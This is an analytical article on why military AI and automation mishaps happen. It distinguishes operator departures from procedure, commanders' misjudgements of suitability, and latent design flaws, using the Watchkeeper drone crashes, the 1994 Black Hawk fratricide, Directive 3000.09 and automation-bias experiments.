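# Misuse, Misjudgement and Design Flaws as Causes of Military AI Mishaps

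## Military AI, validated use and the three causes of mishaps

Armed forces use artificial intelligence and older kinds of automation to find and rank targets, steer munitions and, in some air defences, decide when to fire. These systems sometimes contribute to mishaps, which are unintended events in military activity that cause death, injury or damage. Official definitions of a mishap are narrower. Some of the best-documented cases are fratricides, in which a force mistakenly kills its own or allied troops. In the Iraq war of 2003, for example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets.

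Explanations of these mishaps usually involve one or more of three causes. Out-of-procedure use occurs when operators use the system for a task, in a condition or by a method that testing did not cover. A suitability misjudgement occurs when a commander wrongly believes that the system suits its assigned task, setting or pace. A latent design flaw is a fault in software, data, interface or integration with other equipment that was present when the system entered service but that testers did not find or did not understand.

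Validated use means use for the tasks, in the conditions and by the procedures for which testing has shown that the system works. Although people often call a weapon itself "validated", validation is better understood as applying to a machine and a particular way of using it. There can be solid evidence that a radar and its software work in a desert with few aircraft overhead, and almost none that they work beside a busy air corridor. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly called Directive 3000.09, contains the same idea in one of its ethical principles, under which AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing must cover their safety and effectiveness within those uses.

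### From specification to use

Suppose an army wants software for a small reconnaissance drone. The software will search the video feed for tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles and draw a box round each one. The crew will report confirmed vehicles to the artillery.

The work begins with a specification that the software must find nine in ten such vehicles by day, in open country, from no higher than 1,500 metres, while drawing at most one false box per flying hour. The specification does not cover how well the software performs in other conditions, such as at dusk or over a town.

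Engineers then run developmental tests, which compare the product with that specification. They try the software on footage kept out of its training, fly it over a test range, and count correct and false detections. Operational tests put typical users in realistic conditions. Ordinary drone crews, short of sleep and with a poor radio link, look for vehicles that an opposing team has hidden under nets. A product can pass the developmental tests and fail the operational ones because crews misread the screen or because the specification didn't cover nets.

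The tests establish the system's limits. In this case, the software does well by day in the open, misses half the vehicles under nets, and sometimes puts a box round a farm tractor. The army then writes tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the methods a unit is trained to follow when using the system. Because of the tractors, the crew must look at every box through a thermal camera before reporting a target. The drone, the software and the thermal check passed operational testing together, so if the crew skips the check, the test results no longer describe how the unit is using the system. Crews learn these limits and procedures on a course. A commander decides where to send them and what to ask of them, and an operator looks at each box and decides whether to report it.

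A latent design flaw enters near the start of this chain. Suppose almost all the training footage showed tanks moving in dry country, so the software in effect responds to dust plumes. The test range was also dry, so the software scored well and the drone went into service with the flaw.

Suitability misjudgement occurs when the commander assigns the drone. He sends it over farmland at harvest time and wants so many targets a day that each thermal check can last only a few seconds. The crew may follow every written procedure and still report a tractor as a tank.

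Out-of-procedure use is the last cause to arise, and it starts with the crew. They might fly at 2,500 metres to avoid ground fire, or stop doing the thermal check because the boxes have been right all week. They may not know that they have left validated use, perhaps because the altitude limit was in an annex that no instructor mentioned. Describing their use as out-of-procedure therefore does not by itself mean they are to blame.

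Each version of the story ends with shells falling on a tractor, and real cases usually involve more than one of the causes. A crew may skip the check because the commander's quota leaves no time for it, and the commander may have set the quota after reading a list of limits that did not mention dust.

Engineers would probably describe much of this as distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it processes in use. The term does not establish who is responsible, because a developer can cause the shift by collecting too little footage, a commander by choosing a new region, or a crew by flying too high. Some of the shift is unavoidable. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton quotes Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who holds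 that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample on which developers build and verify a system.

### Kinds of military AI

How far a lesson from one mishap applies to another depends on the kind of system involved. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military system does not always apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. Four kinds of system matter for mishaps.

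Automated weapons of Patriot's generation follow rules that engineers wrote, such as classifying a radar track as a missile if it has a certain speed and angle of descent. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what they can do after activation, not by the technology inside them. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. Neither definition mentions machine learning. A decades-old air defence battery in automatic mode can therefore qualify as autonomous, while a neural network that only points out tanks to a gunner does not make the gunner's weapon autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for an update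 of the definitions.

In machine-learning recognition, developers show a model many labelled images and adjust its numerical weights until its labels match theirs. Nobody writes a rule for "tank" that an engineer could check later. The dust-plume flaw would be in the footage and the weights, so an engineer could read every line of the code without seeing it.

A decision-support system gathers, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. Wood and colleagues date such software to the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees; developers now train much of it on data. A current example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir, which identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that this job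 had taken eight or nine separate systems. Lyngaas also quotes a retired general, Michael Kurilla, on a targeting system at US Central Command that could deal with over a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds across all the staff who share the work. At that pace, a person's decision may be little more than a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

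Language models generate text in response to requests in ordinary words, and they can work inside decision-support software. Lyngaas's sources said that US forces used one, Anthropic's Claude, to sift data and flag potential targets in the Iran war of 2026. Language models are harder to validate than a tank detector, which has one task whose conditions testers can list. Because a language model accepts almost any question, an operator can leave validated use just by typing a new one, and the screen may look no different.

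A single product can also include several kinds of AI. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues describe, combines image recognition, text analysis, alerts based on user-defined rules, and a plain-language query box. If such a product generated a bad target, attributing the error to "the AI" would do little to identify the cause.

Full public accident reports exist almost only for automated weapons. British and American bodies, for example, examined the Patriot shootdowns in detail. For other kinds of system, the public has mostly news reports, company claims and unfinished inquiries, such as the Pentagon's inquiry into the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which was still unpublished in late October. Lessons from the older weapons apply only partly to systems that use neural networks. Findings about attention, training and workload probably still apply, because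 an operator with seconds to judge a recommendation is in much the same position whether a rule or a neural network produced it. Findings about software apply less well, because engineers can read and rewrite a faulty classification rule, but a neural network has no such rule to rewrite.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use. The Department of Defense requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic developmental and operational tests. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. The weapon must work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. Testers must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the text comes to requiring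 a search for latent design flaws.

After a system is fielded, any change to it must go through appropriate tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in its design or operational environment that call for more testing. In principle, moving a weapon from desert to farmland should lead the service to ask whether the earlier test results still hold.

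The directive gives procedures and training the same standing as tests. Together they are to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated. An earlier version, which the Department of Defense (2017) had amended, stated that these measures "will ensure" it. The newer wording reflects more accurately what testing can do, but somebody now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

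In one case, the directive's classification of a weapon depends on the procedures its crew follows. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on a target that its own seeker picks up. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a crew ignores those procedures and fires into a crowded shipping lane, the missile arguably no longer meets that definition.

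The directive also requires the civilian secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies to certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities and doctrine, and in the tactics, techniques and procedures for using it. They must review training and procedures periodically so that "operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and show the system's status.

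Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or function, must use these weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, TTPs". This clause bears most directly on suitability misjudgement, but it offers little protection because a commander who misjudges a system sincerely believes that he is complying. A statement of the system's limits could correct him if it reaches him and he understands it.

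The text's definition of "failure" lists human error, faulty human-machine interaction, software coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations together, without separating them as causes of mishaps. The text also says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not avoiding all risk by never firing.

The directive also has gaps in coverage. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, when the officials must also confirm that somebody will watch for changes in environment, data inputs and use. Operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other materiel don't need this approval, but the testing and training rules still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases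 of urgent military need. More important for current practice, the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". The invented drone would fall outside it. On a plain reading, decision-support software or a language model that is not part of a weapon would too, even if its output is used in many strikes.

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects and reported in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously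 after deployment. Ten projects, some of them at an early stage, cannot represent all of the more than 300. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because monitoring is how a force would find out that conditions had drifted from those in which a system was tested.

It is not certain that the 2023 text is still in force. It was in May 2026, when Lyngaas wrote, but on 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) until 3 September to issue an update. No new version had appeared in news coverage by 4 December, but this is weak evidence that the 2023 text still stands, because the Pentagon does not always announce such changes. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, and the change became known only when Bloomberg obtained the document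 and reported on it in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas it says that humans initiate actions in current practice.

Pressure to field equipment quickly also affects how much anyone knows about its limits. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone systems that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals so that operators can use the system while others complete the longer-term documentation. Once reviewers have examined a system's safety for a given use, the services may not order a second review unless a material change has added to the risk. There is a good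 reason for this, since a base that waits months for a defence against drones is also in danger, and the memo counts a delivery as a success only once operators have the training to use the system lawfully and safely. But if the unfinished documentation includes the system's limits, the first crews will not know where validated use ends.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, shaped the vocabulary for how people deal with automation by distinguishing use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without properly considering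 how it will affect human performance.

Their "misuse" means relying on the software too much, which is much narrower than the everyday meaning and narrower than out-of-procedure use. The drone crew that flies at 2,500 metres but studies every box carefully has left validated use without relying on the software too much, unlike a crew that approves every box without checking. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias". It can also occur within the procedures, if these require only an operator's approval and he gives it without thinking. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's studies of the Patriot shootdowns, wrote in 2017 that humans are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails, as Brookings reports. If he is right, telling operators to pay attention will not help much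 by itself, and a doctrine that moves them from initiating actions to monitoring them gives them a job they do very badly.

"Abuse" overlaps with both of the other causes. It includes the designer who built a screen that no tired crew could read and the commander who set an impossible quota, because both disregarded what people can do. It excludes the dust-plume flaw, which has nothing to do with human performance. Disuse has no counterpart among the three causes, although it can be deadly, because a crew that has switched off a warning after a week of false alarms will not hear it when the threat is real.

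Identifying the cause of a mishap matters because each cause requires a different response from different people. When crews have departed from procedures, their units can retrain them, supervise them and enforce the rules. A suitability misjudgement requires a new command decision, such as using another system, operating in another area or slowing the pace, and more crew training will not correct it. For a latent design flaw, developers must redesign the system and testers must test it again, and until they finish, every unit that has the system has the flaw. A wrong diagnosis can leave the problem unfixed. If the army disciplines the drone crew but leaves the software as it is, the next crew can obey every rule and still hit a tractor. If it rebuilds the software when the real cause was the skipped thermal check, crews using the new version will still skip the check.

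## How operators come to use AI outside its validated procedures

Crews usually depart from validated procedures while trying to do their job well, and often don't notice they have done so. The hypothetical drone crew skipped its thermal check because the software had been right all week, and nothing on the screen changed when the crew skipped it. Other crews use a system for a new task or in new conditions, override a safeguard, or rely on a function the system doesn't have. Each of these departures has a different trigger and leads to a different kind of error.

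### New tasks, new conditions and missing functions

Suppose a convoy commander asks the drone crew whether the road through a wood is clear. The software is already running, so the crew flies along the road, sees no boxes and reports that there are no tanks. The crew is using the software for a new task. The testers established how far a crew can trust a box after checking the vehicle through the thermal camera, but the commander is relying on the absence of boxes, which leaves the crew nothing to check. The software misses half the vehicles under nets, so a single tank hidden under a net has an even chance of going unreported. The crew's written rules don't forbid this use because nobody thought to include it.

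In a new environment, a crew may keep following every step of a procedure after it has stopped working. The change is usually outside the crew's control, such as weather, ground fire or a move to another front. A crew that trained in winter may not know that a tractor and a tank can look much alike through a thermal camera on a hot afternoon. It does the check but accepts the tractor as a tank, and false identifications get through at a rate that nobody has measured.

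Crews can also rely on a function that the tool doesn't have. The user documents for Watchkeeper, a British Army reconnaissance drone, described it as an all-weather aircraft. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, then head of the Defence Safety Authority, which investigates British military accidents. He wrote that the description was untrue and had probably led operators to expect more than the aircraft could do. An operator who believes such a description mistakenly leaves out a step, such as a delay for fog, because he thinks the machine has made it unnecessary. Patriot crews' trust in automation was a related problem, and staff expectations of Maven may have been another.

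### What a dropped cross-check costs

In a hypothetical example, a unit's software makes 1,000 identifications, of which 20 are false. The procedure requires a second check, which catches 80 per cent of the false ones and leaves 4. A crew that drops the check passes on all 20, five times as many.

The crew can hardly see this happening. The check catches an error in about one in 62 identifications, and if errors occur at random, some 45 per cent of crews will catch none in their first 50 identifications. The check looks like a waste of time to those crews, especially if a commander is pressing them to go faster. They save time from the day they drop it, but nobody discovers the extra false identifications unless somebody inspects the targets afterwards.

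The calculation assumes that the check can catch any kind of error equally well. But the second check might consist of looking up a building in the same database that the software took its label from. If 15 of the 20 errors come from out-of-date entries in that database, the check will confirm all 15. It will catch 80 per cent of the other 5, which is 4, so 16 false identifications will remain. In general, if a share *s* of the errors comes from the common source, the check leaves 20 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − *s*)) of them. That is 4 when *s* is zero, 12 when it is a half and 20 when it is one.

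A crew that drops a check of this kind loses little accuracy. Keeping the check may even do some harm, because people tend to feel surer of an answer they have seen twice.

### Watchkeeper and the master override

The Watchkeeper crashes are the best public record of what can happen when a crew overrides automatic protections. The aircraft lands itself. Its crew sends commands from a container on the ground, and an onboard computer moves the control surfaces according to rules that engineers wrote.

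Watchkeeper drone WK031 crashed on 16 October 2014 on its approach to West Wales Airport. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* identifies the crew as civilians from UAV Tactical Systems, which manufactures the drone. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the official report, precautions the crew took because of the weather caused the system to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The aircraft then pitched nose down, as it would to press its nose wheel on to a runway, and hit the ground. The precautions involved overriding the landing system's protections. At a follow-up meeting in March 2015, the prime contractor, Thales UK, gave a presentation on the use of "master override" in the accident.

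By the end of that year a second aircraft, WK006, had crashed in much the same way. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes how the aircraft detects touchdown. A prototype had a mechanical switch on the main landing gear. Such switches had sometimes failed on an earlier drone, the Hermes 450, and rough landing strips made damage more likely, so Thales replaced the switch with software that infers touchdown from the aircraft's motion. When the main wheels hit a runway, the aircraft jolts upwards and its nose drops. The software registers a "ground touch" when the difference between pitch rate and vertical acceleration passes a threshold.

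A gust could produce a similar movement in the air, so the software checks for it only during a limited window. The window normally opens when two laser altimeters measure a height of less than one metre. At that height, wrongly detecting a ground touch can do little damage.

The landing system also breaks off an approach if it detects any of about twenty problems. Crews can override twelve of these individually. Master override cancels every automatic abort at once and leaves only the crew's own abort button. The guidance recommended master override when another circuit would put life at greater risk.

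Less obviously, master override also changes how the computer responds if the laser altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach. The computer disregards both of them and opens the ground-touch window at 20 metres. The designers chose the greater height to allow for errors in satellite positioning, but it means a sharp enough nose-down movement can count as a landing anywhere in the last 20 metres of the descent.

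On 2 November 2015 an Army crew flew WK006 from Boscombe Down in fog. The captain was an instructor, and the pilot and payload operator were on their first flight since finishing the conversion course. The captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw the weather as a chance to show the two graduates how the system worked in poor conditions and to build their confidence in it. When the crew returned in the afternoon, the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The ground equipment that normally guides a landing was out of order, so the aircraft would have to land by satellite positioning.

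The crew selected an override for altitude deviation, as the reference cards directed for cloud. The aircraft still aborted twice, each time with the message "land status timeout", which is not listed in the inquiry's table of abort causes. After consulting the authorising officer, the crew selected master override. On the third approach, at 23 feet (about seven metres), the aircraft pitched 35 degrees nose down and struck the runway about 100 metres short of its touchdown point. That height was far above the normal window but well inside the enlarged one. Nobody was hurt. The Register reported that the inquiry panel called the landing logic flawed and thought other conditions might also produce a false ground touch.

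The panel also judged that the crew chose master override prematurely. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) found no evidence that anyone had formally weighed the risk of the override. The authorising officer had received no training specific to authorising Watchkeeper flights, and he could not discuss the problem fully because he had not put on a headset. The flying supervisor, who was not qualified on Watchkeeper, learned of the problem only when the aircraft crashed.

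The crew had enough fuel to stay in the air while they called the manufacturer for advice before deciding. WK006 had taken off with about 79 kilograms and burned about 6 an hour, so after less than five hours in the air it could have circled for roughly another seven. According to the panel, crews of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones routinely seek such advice.

The crew had followed the rules on weather. The aircraft's documents set no formal limits on cloud or visibility for landing, and the special procedure for landing in cloud had become normal. The panel counted both as contributory factors. The labels could also mislead operators. A footnote in the report lists as a known problem that the overrides for ground proximity and altitude deviation "are swapped". Operators who are used to known faults like this may come to treat an automatic abort as another fault to work around.

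The laser altimeters are an example of two checks with a common weakness. The altitude deviation override existed because cloud under the aircraft caused false warnings that the ground was near. A second laser pointing into the same cloud offers little protection against these warnings.

The override and the software both contributed to the mishap. Master override allowed the flaw in the landing logic to take effect, and with sound logic the third approach might well have ended in an ordinary landing. A repair to Watchkeeper's written landing rules would not carry over to machine-learning systems, but the lesson about overrides probably would, since a crew that switches off a protection may not know what else depends on it.

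Later losses had other causes. Janes reports that ice in an airspeed probe disrupted the flight controls of a Watchkeeper that stalled in February 2017. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a later head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for making it disproportionately complex to operate.

### Practical drift

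A single hurried decision in a control cabin can cause an accident, but perhaps more often a unit moves away from its procedures over months. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of a shootdown over northern Iraq. Coalition aircraft had flown in the area for about three years when, on 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters destroyed two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in a no-fly zone, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar aircraft was overhead, and its crew had been in contact with the helicopters.

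In Snook's explanation, planners write rules for an entire operation, assuming that its units will have to coordinate closely. On most days the units hardly interact, and the rules seem needlessly burdensome. Each unit finds shortcuts that suit its own work. The shortcuts succeed, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job. Then a rare event brings the units together, and each one acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

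In Iraq, the written plan required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopters had long been going in earlier because their work could not wait. Helicopter crews also stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone. Their transponders, which answer electronic challenges from friendly aircraft, were also set to the code for outside the zone, apparently because nobody had told the Army that a different code applied inside. The radar crew had come to see helicopters as hardly its responsibility. The fighter pilots got no satisfactory reply to their electronic challenge, and the radar crew did not tell them that friendly helicopters were there. After a brief visual pass, the pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds.

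This case involved crewed aircraft, radar and simple automatic identification, but its lesson applies well to AI because it concerns what one unit believes about another. In the earlier example of 1,000 identifications, the drone crew might drop its second check because the artillery staff look at every target anyway. The artillery staff, busy and short of people, might stop looking closely because they think the drone crew is still doing that check. Each unit would then believe there were 4 false targets or fewer, when there were 20.

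Investigators look for drift after accidents, so published accounts tend to miss units that depart from the manual for years without harm. Most units probably depart from it somewhere. Forces News reports that a British inquiry into a Lynx helicopter crash in Afghanistan found "procedural drift" in a squadron that was "under-resourced for its task". The Lynx was crewed and automation was not central to the case, but the squadron's shortage of resources suggests that telling a unit to follow the manual may achieve little if it lacks the people to do so.

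### Losing the skill to take over

Procedures for automated systems usually tell the operator to step in when the machine goes wrong, which assumes that he still can. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how automation turns air defence operators from people who run a system into people who supervise it. Drawing on earlier research, it identifies two main kinds of problem, loss of situational awareness and decay of skill.

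Situational awareness here means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator who classifies radar tracks by hand practises all three with every track. If software classifies them, he sees mostly finished answers. He may still notice a new symbol on the screen but be slower to work out why it is there or where it will go.

Operators' skill decays for a similar reason. The software handles the routine cases that operators used to practise on, so they are left with the cases it cannot handle, which tend to be difficult and sudden. After a year of supervising, an operator may therefore face harder decisions than before, having made fewer decisions recently.

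A small change of setting can make a large difference to what an operator practises. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the next, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. The first setting requires a decision each time, but under the second the operator can simply let the time run out, and will learn very little from a month of doing so.

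The primer summarises other people's research and does not measure how quickly air defence crews lose their skills. It warns only that, for many automated systems, including air defence, nobody yet understood well what the supervisor's job involved or how to train people for it.

Crews that lose a skill can depart from procedure even when they are not looking for a shortcut. If the manual says to identify a doubtful vehicle by eye, and the operators have not done so for months, they may accept the software's label because they no longer trust their own judgement. Watchkeeper crews had no manual flying to fall back on. The pilot of WK006 had 48 hours of live flying on the type and 78 in simulators, but the skill he and his colleagues needed was diagnosis. They had to work out why the computer would not land the aircraft and whether it was safe to override it.

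### Experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion

Experiments can show how often people accept bad advice from a machine. Accident reports cannot, because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The researchers invited 529 cadets in May 2025 and offered them a tiny amount of course credit. They drew the public sample from a 2022 survey in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

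Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They completed five practice rounds, then ten scored rounds in which part of the picture was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

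The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see that the AI was wrong. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers also estimated the probability of switching when the AI's advice was wrong, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. It was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

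Cadets also paid attention to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the source had been extensively tested in the relevant conditions, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction between the two. The cadets' response is weak evidence that plainly stating a system's limits may affect how soldiers use it.

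Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In the experiment, cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias.

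That conclusion looks doubtful. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so a figure of 44 per cent of all trials would mean that participants rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot use their measure to separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

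The result on automation bias is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting statistically for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but it cannot account for the three years between the surveys or the cadets all being at one American institution.

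The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. In that survey, bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. If soldiers show the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some operators trust it too much.

These findings do not show how a combat crew will behave. The cadets looked at still pictures for a few minutes, knowing that a mistake would kill nobody. They were not tired, worked alone and had no commander asking for targets. Many real operators are enlisted soldiers, whose education differs from the cadets'. The study also did not test errors of omission, in which a person misses a threat because the machine gave no alert, which is the danger the convoy commander in the wood faces.

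A 12-minute survey cannot reproduce months of success with the same tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The AI in the West Point experiment was designed to be wrong about half the time. Operators' trust in consistently accurate software could well be stronger than the trust the experiment measured.

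### Improvisation and silent drift

Many soldiers would object that improvisation wins battles and that written procedures lag behind the enemy. The people who wrote the procedures could not foresee every countermeasure, and strict obedience can make a unit predictable. An opponent who learns that a unit's drones stay below 1,500 metres will place guns that reach that high, and a crew that waits for a new manual may lose its aircraft before the manual arrives.

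All this is a good argument for changing procedures quickly, but not for changing them without telling anyone. In Normandy in 1944, American soldiers welded steel prongs to their tanks to break through hedgerows. General Omar Bradley watched a demonstration before he ordered the device for many more tanks, so commanders had seen the soldiers' idea work before it spread.

The drone crew could do something similar. It takes the drone up to 2,500 metres to escape the guns and reports the change that evening. Its commander allows the new height for two weeks and warns the artillery staff that nobody has tested the software at that height. Testers then fly the drone at 2,500 metres over known vehicles and count how many the software misses. The army either writes the new height into its procedures, with the measured error rate, or finds another way to avoid the guns. With silent drift, the crew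 flies just as high but doesn't report it, so the artillery staff go on trusting its reports as before and the testers never learn that the new height needs testing.

Testing changes afterwards is more important for software than it was for the tanks' hedge cutters. A cutter that didn't work would have failed at the first hedge, but a crew can drop a cross-check and see no ill effect for weeks.

Official permission does not by itself make an exception safe. Watchkeeper's reference cards allowed crews to land in cloud with a protection overridden, but the panel found that routine use of this procedure had contributed to the crash. A permitted exception needs an end date, and someone should count how often crews use it. If crews land with an override on most foggy days, engineers need to test those landings as normal operations.

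## How commanders misjudge what an AI system is suited to

Commanders grant exceptions to the manual, and their decisions also determine whether it fits the job. They choose where a system goes, how automatic its mode is, how fast its users must work, how many people check its output and what error rate is acceptable. The drone crew, for example, had no say in flying over farmland at harvest time. If commanders choose wrongly, a crew can follow every procedure and still cause a mishap.

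### What the choices do to a crew

What a targeting system has to detect depends on where it is used. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, which strike only on an operator's command. He told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half the targets on his front because the enemy camouflages them. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

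A system's operating mode determines how much a person has to do before it acts. In 2003, for example, the US Army chose to deploy Patriot largely in automatic mode. A mode that requires human approval can also become almost automatic in practice. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson has written a history of Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of her book, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been right every time, but a commander who relies on human approval as a safeguard needs to know how long each approval takes.

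Pace and staffing together limit that time. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison does not include how many errors each team caught.

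Suppose a cell of 20 people works in two shifts, with ten always on duty. They have 240 working hours a day, which is about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets but less than three minutes for each of 5,000. To spend 14 minutes on each of the 5,000, the commander would need 100 people. A crew cannot compensate for the lost time by being more careful. This is only an illustration, because the published figures come from different settings.

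### Why the same software can be right less often

Commanders can also easily miss that the same software produces a larger share of false alerts in places where real targets are rarer. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, detects 90 per cent of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of everything else. If 10 per cent of the objects are real targets, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 targets and wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000 objects, so 67 per cent of its 1,350 alerts are right. If only 1 per cent of the objects are real targets, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 objects, so only 15 per cent of its 585 alerts are right.

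The difference comes from the base rate, *p*, which is the share of objects that are real targets. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With this software, half the alerts are correct when one object in 19 is a real target, and most are false when targets are rarer than that.

A second check by the crew helps less than a commander might expect. Suppose the check rejects 80 per cent of false alerts and never rejects a real target. Where targets are common, 91 per cent of the crew's reports are right. Where they are rare, the crew reports 90 real targets and 99 false ones, so most of its reports are wrong even though it has checked every alert as the manual requires. The crew cannot tell this from the screen, which may even look reassuring because it shows 585 alerts instead of the 1,350 it shows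 where targets are common.

The base rate can also fall while the system stays in one place. If the force destroys 900 of the 1,000 targets in the first week, 100 remain among 9,100 objects. The software then raises 90 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so only one alert in six is right. A commander who keeps the same daily quota because the first week went well is asking the crew to find targets at the same rate when nine in ten have already been destroyed.

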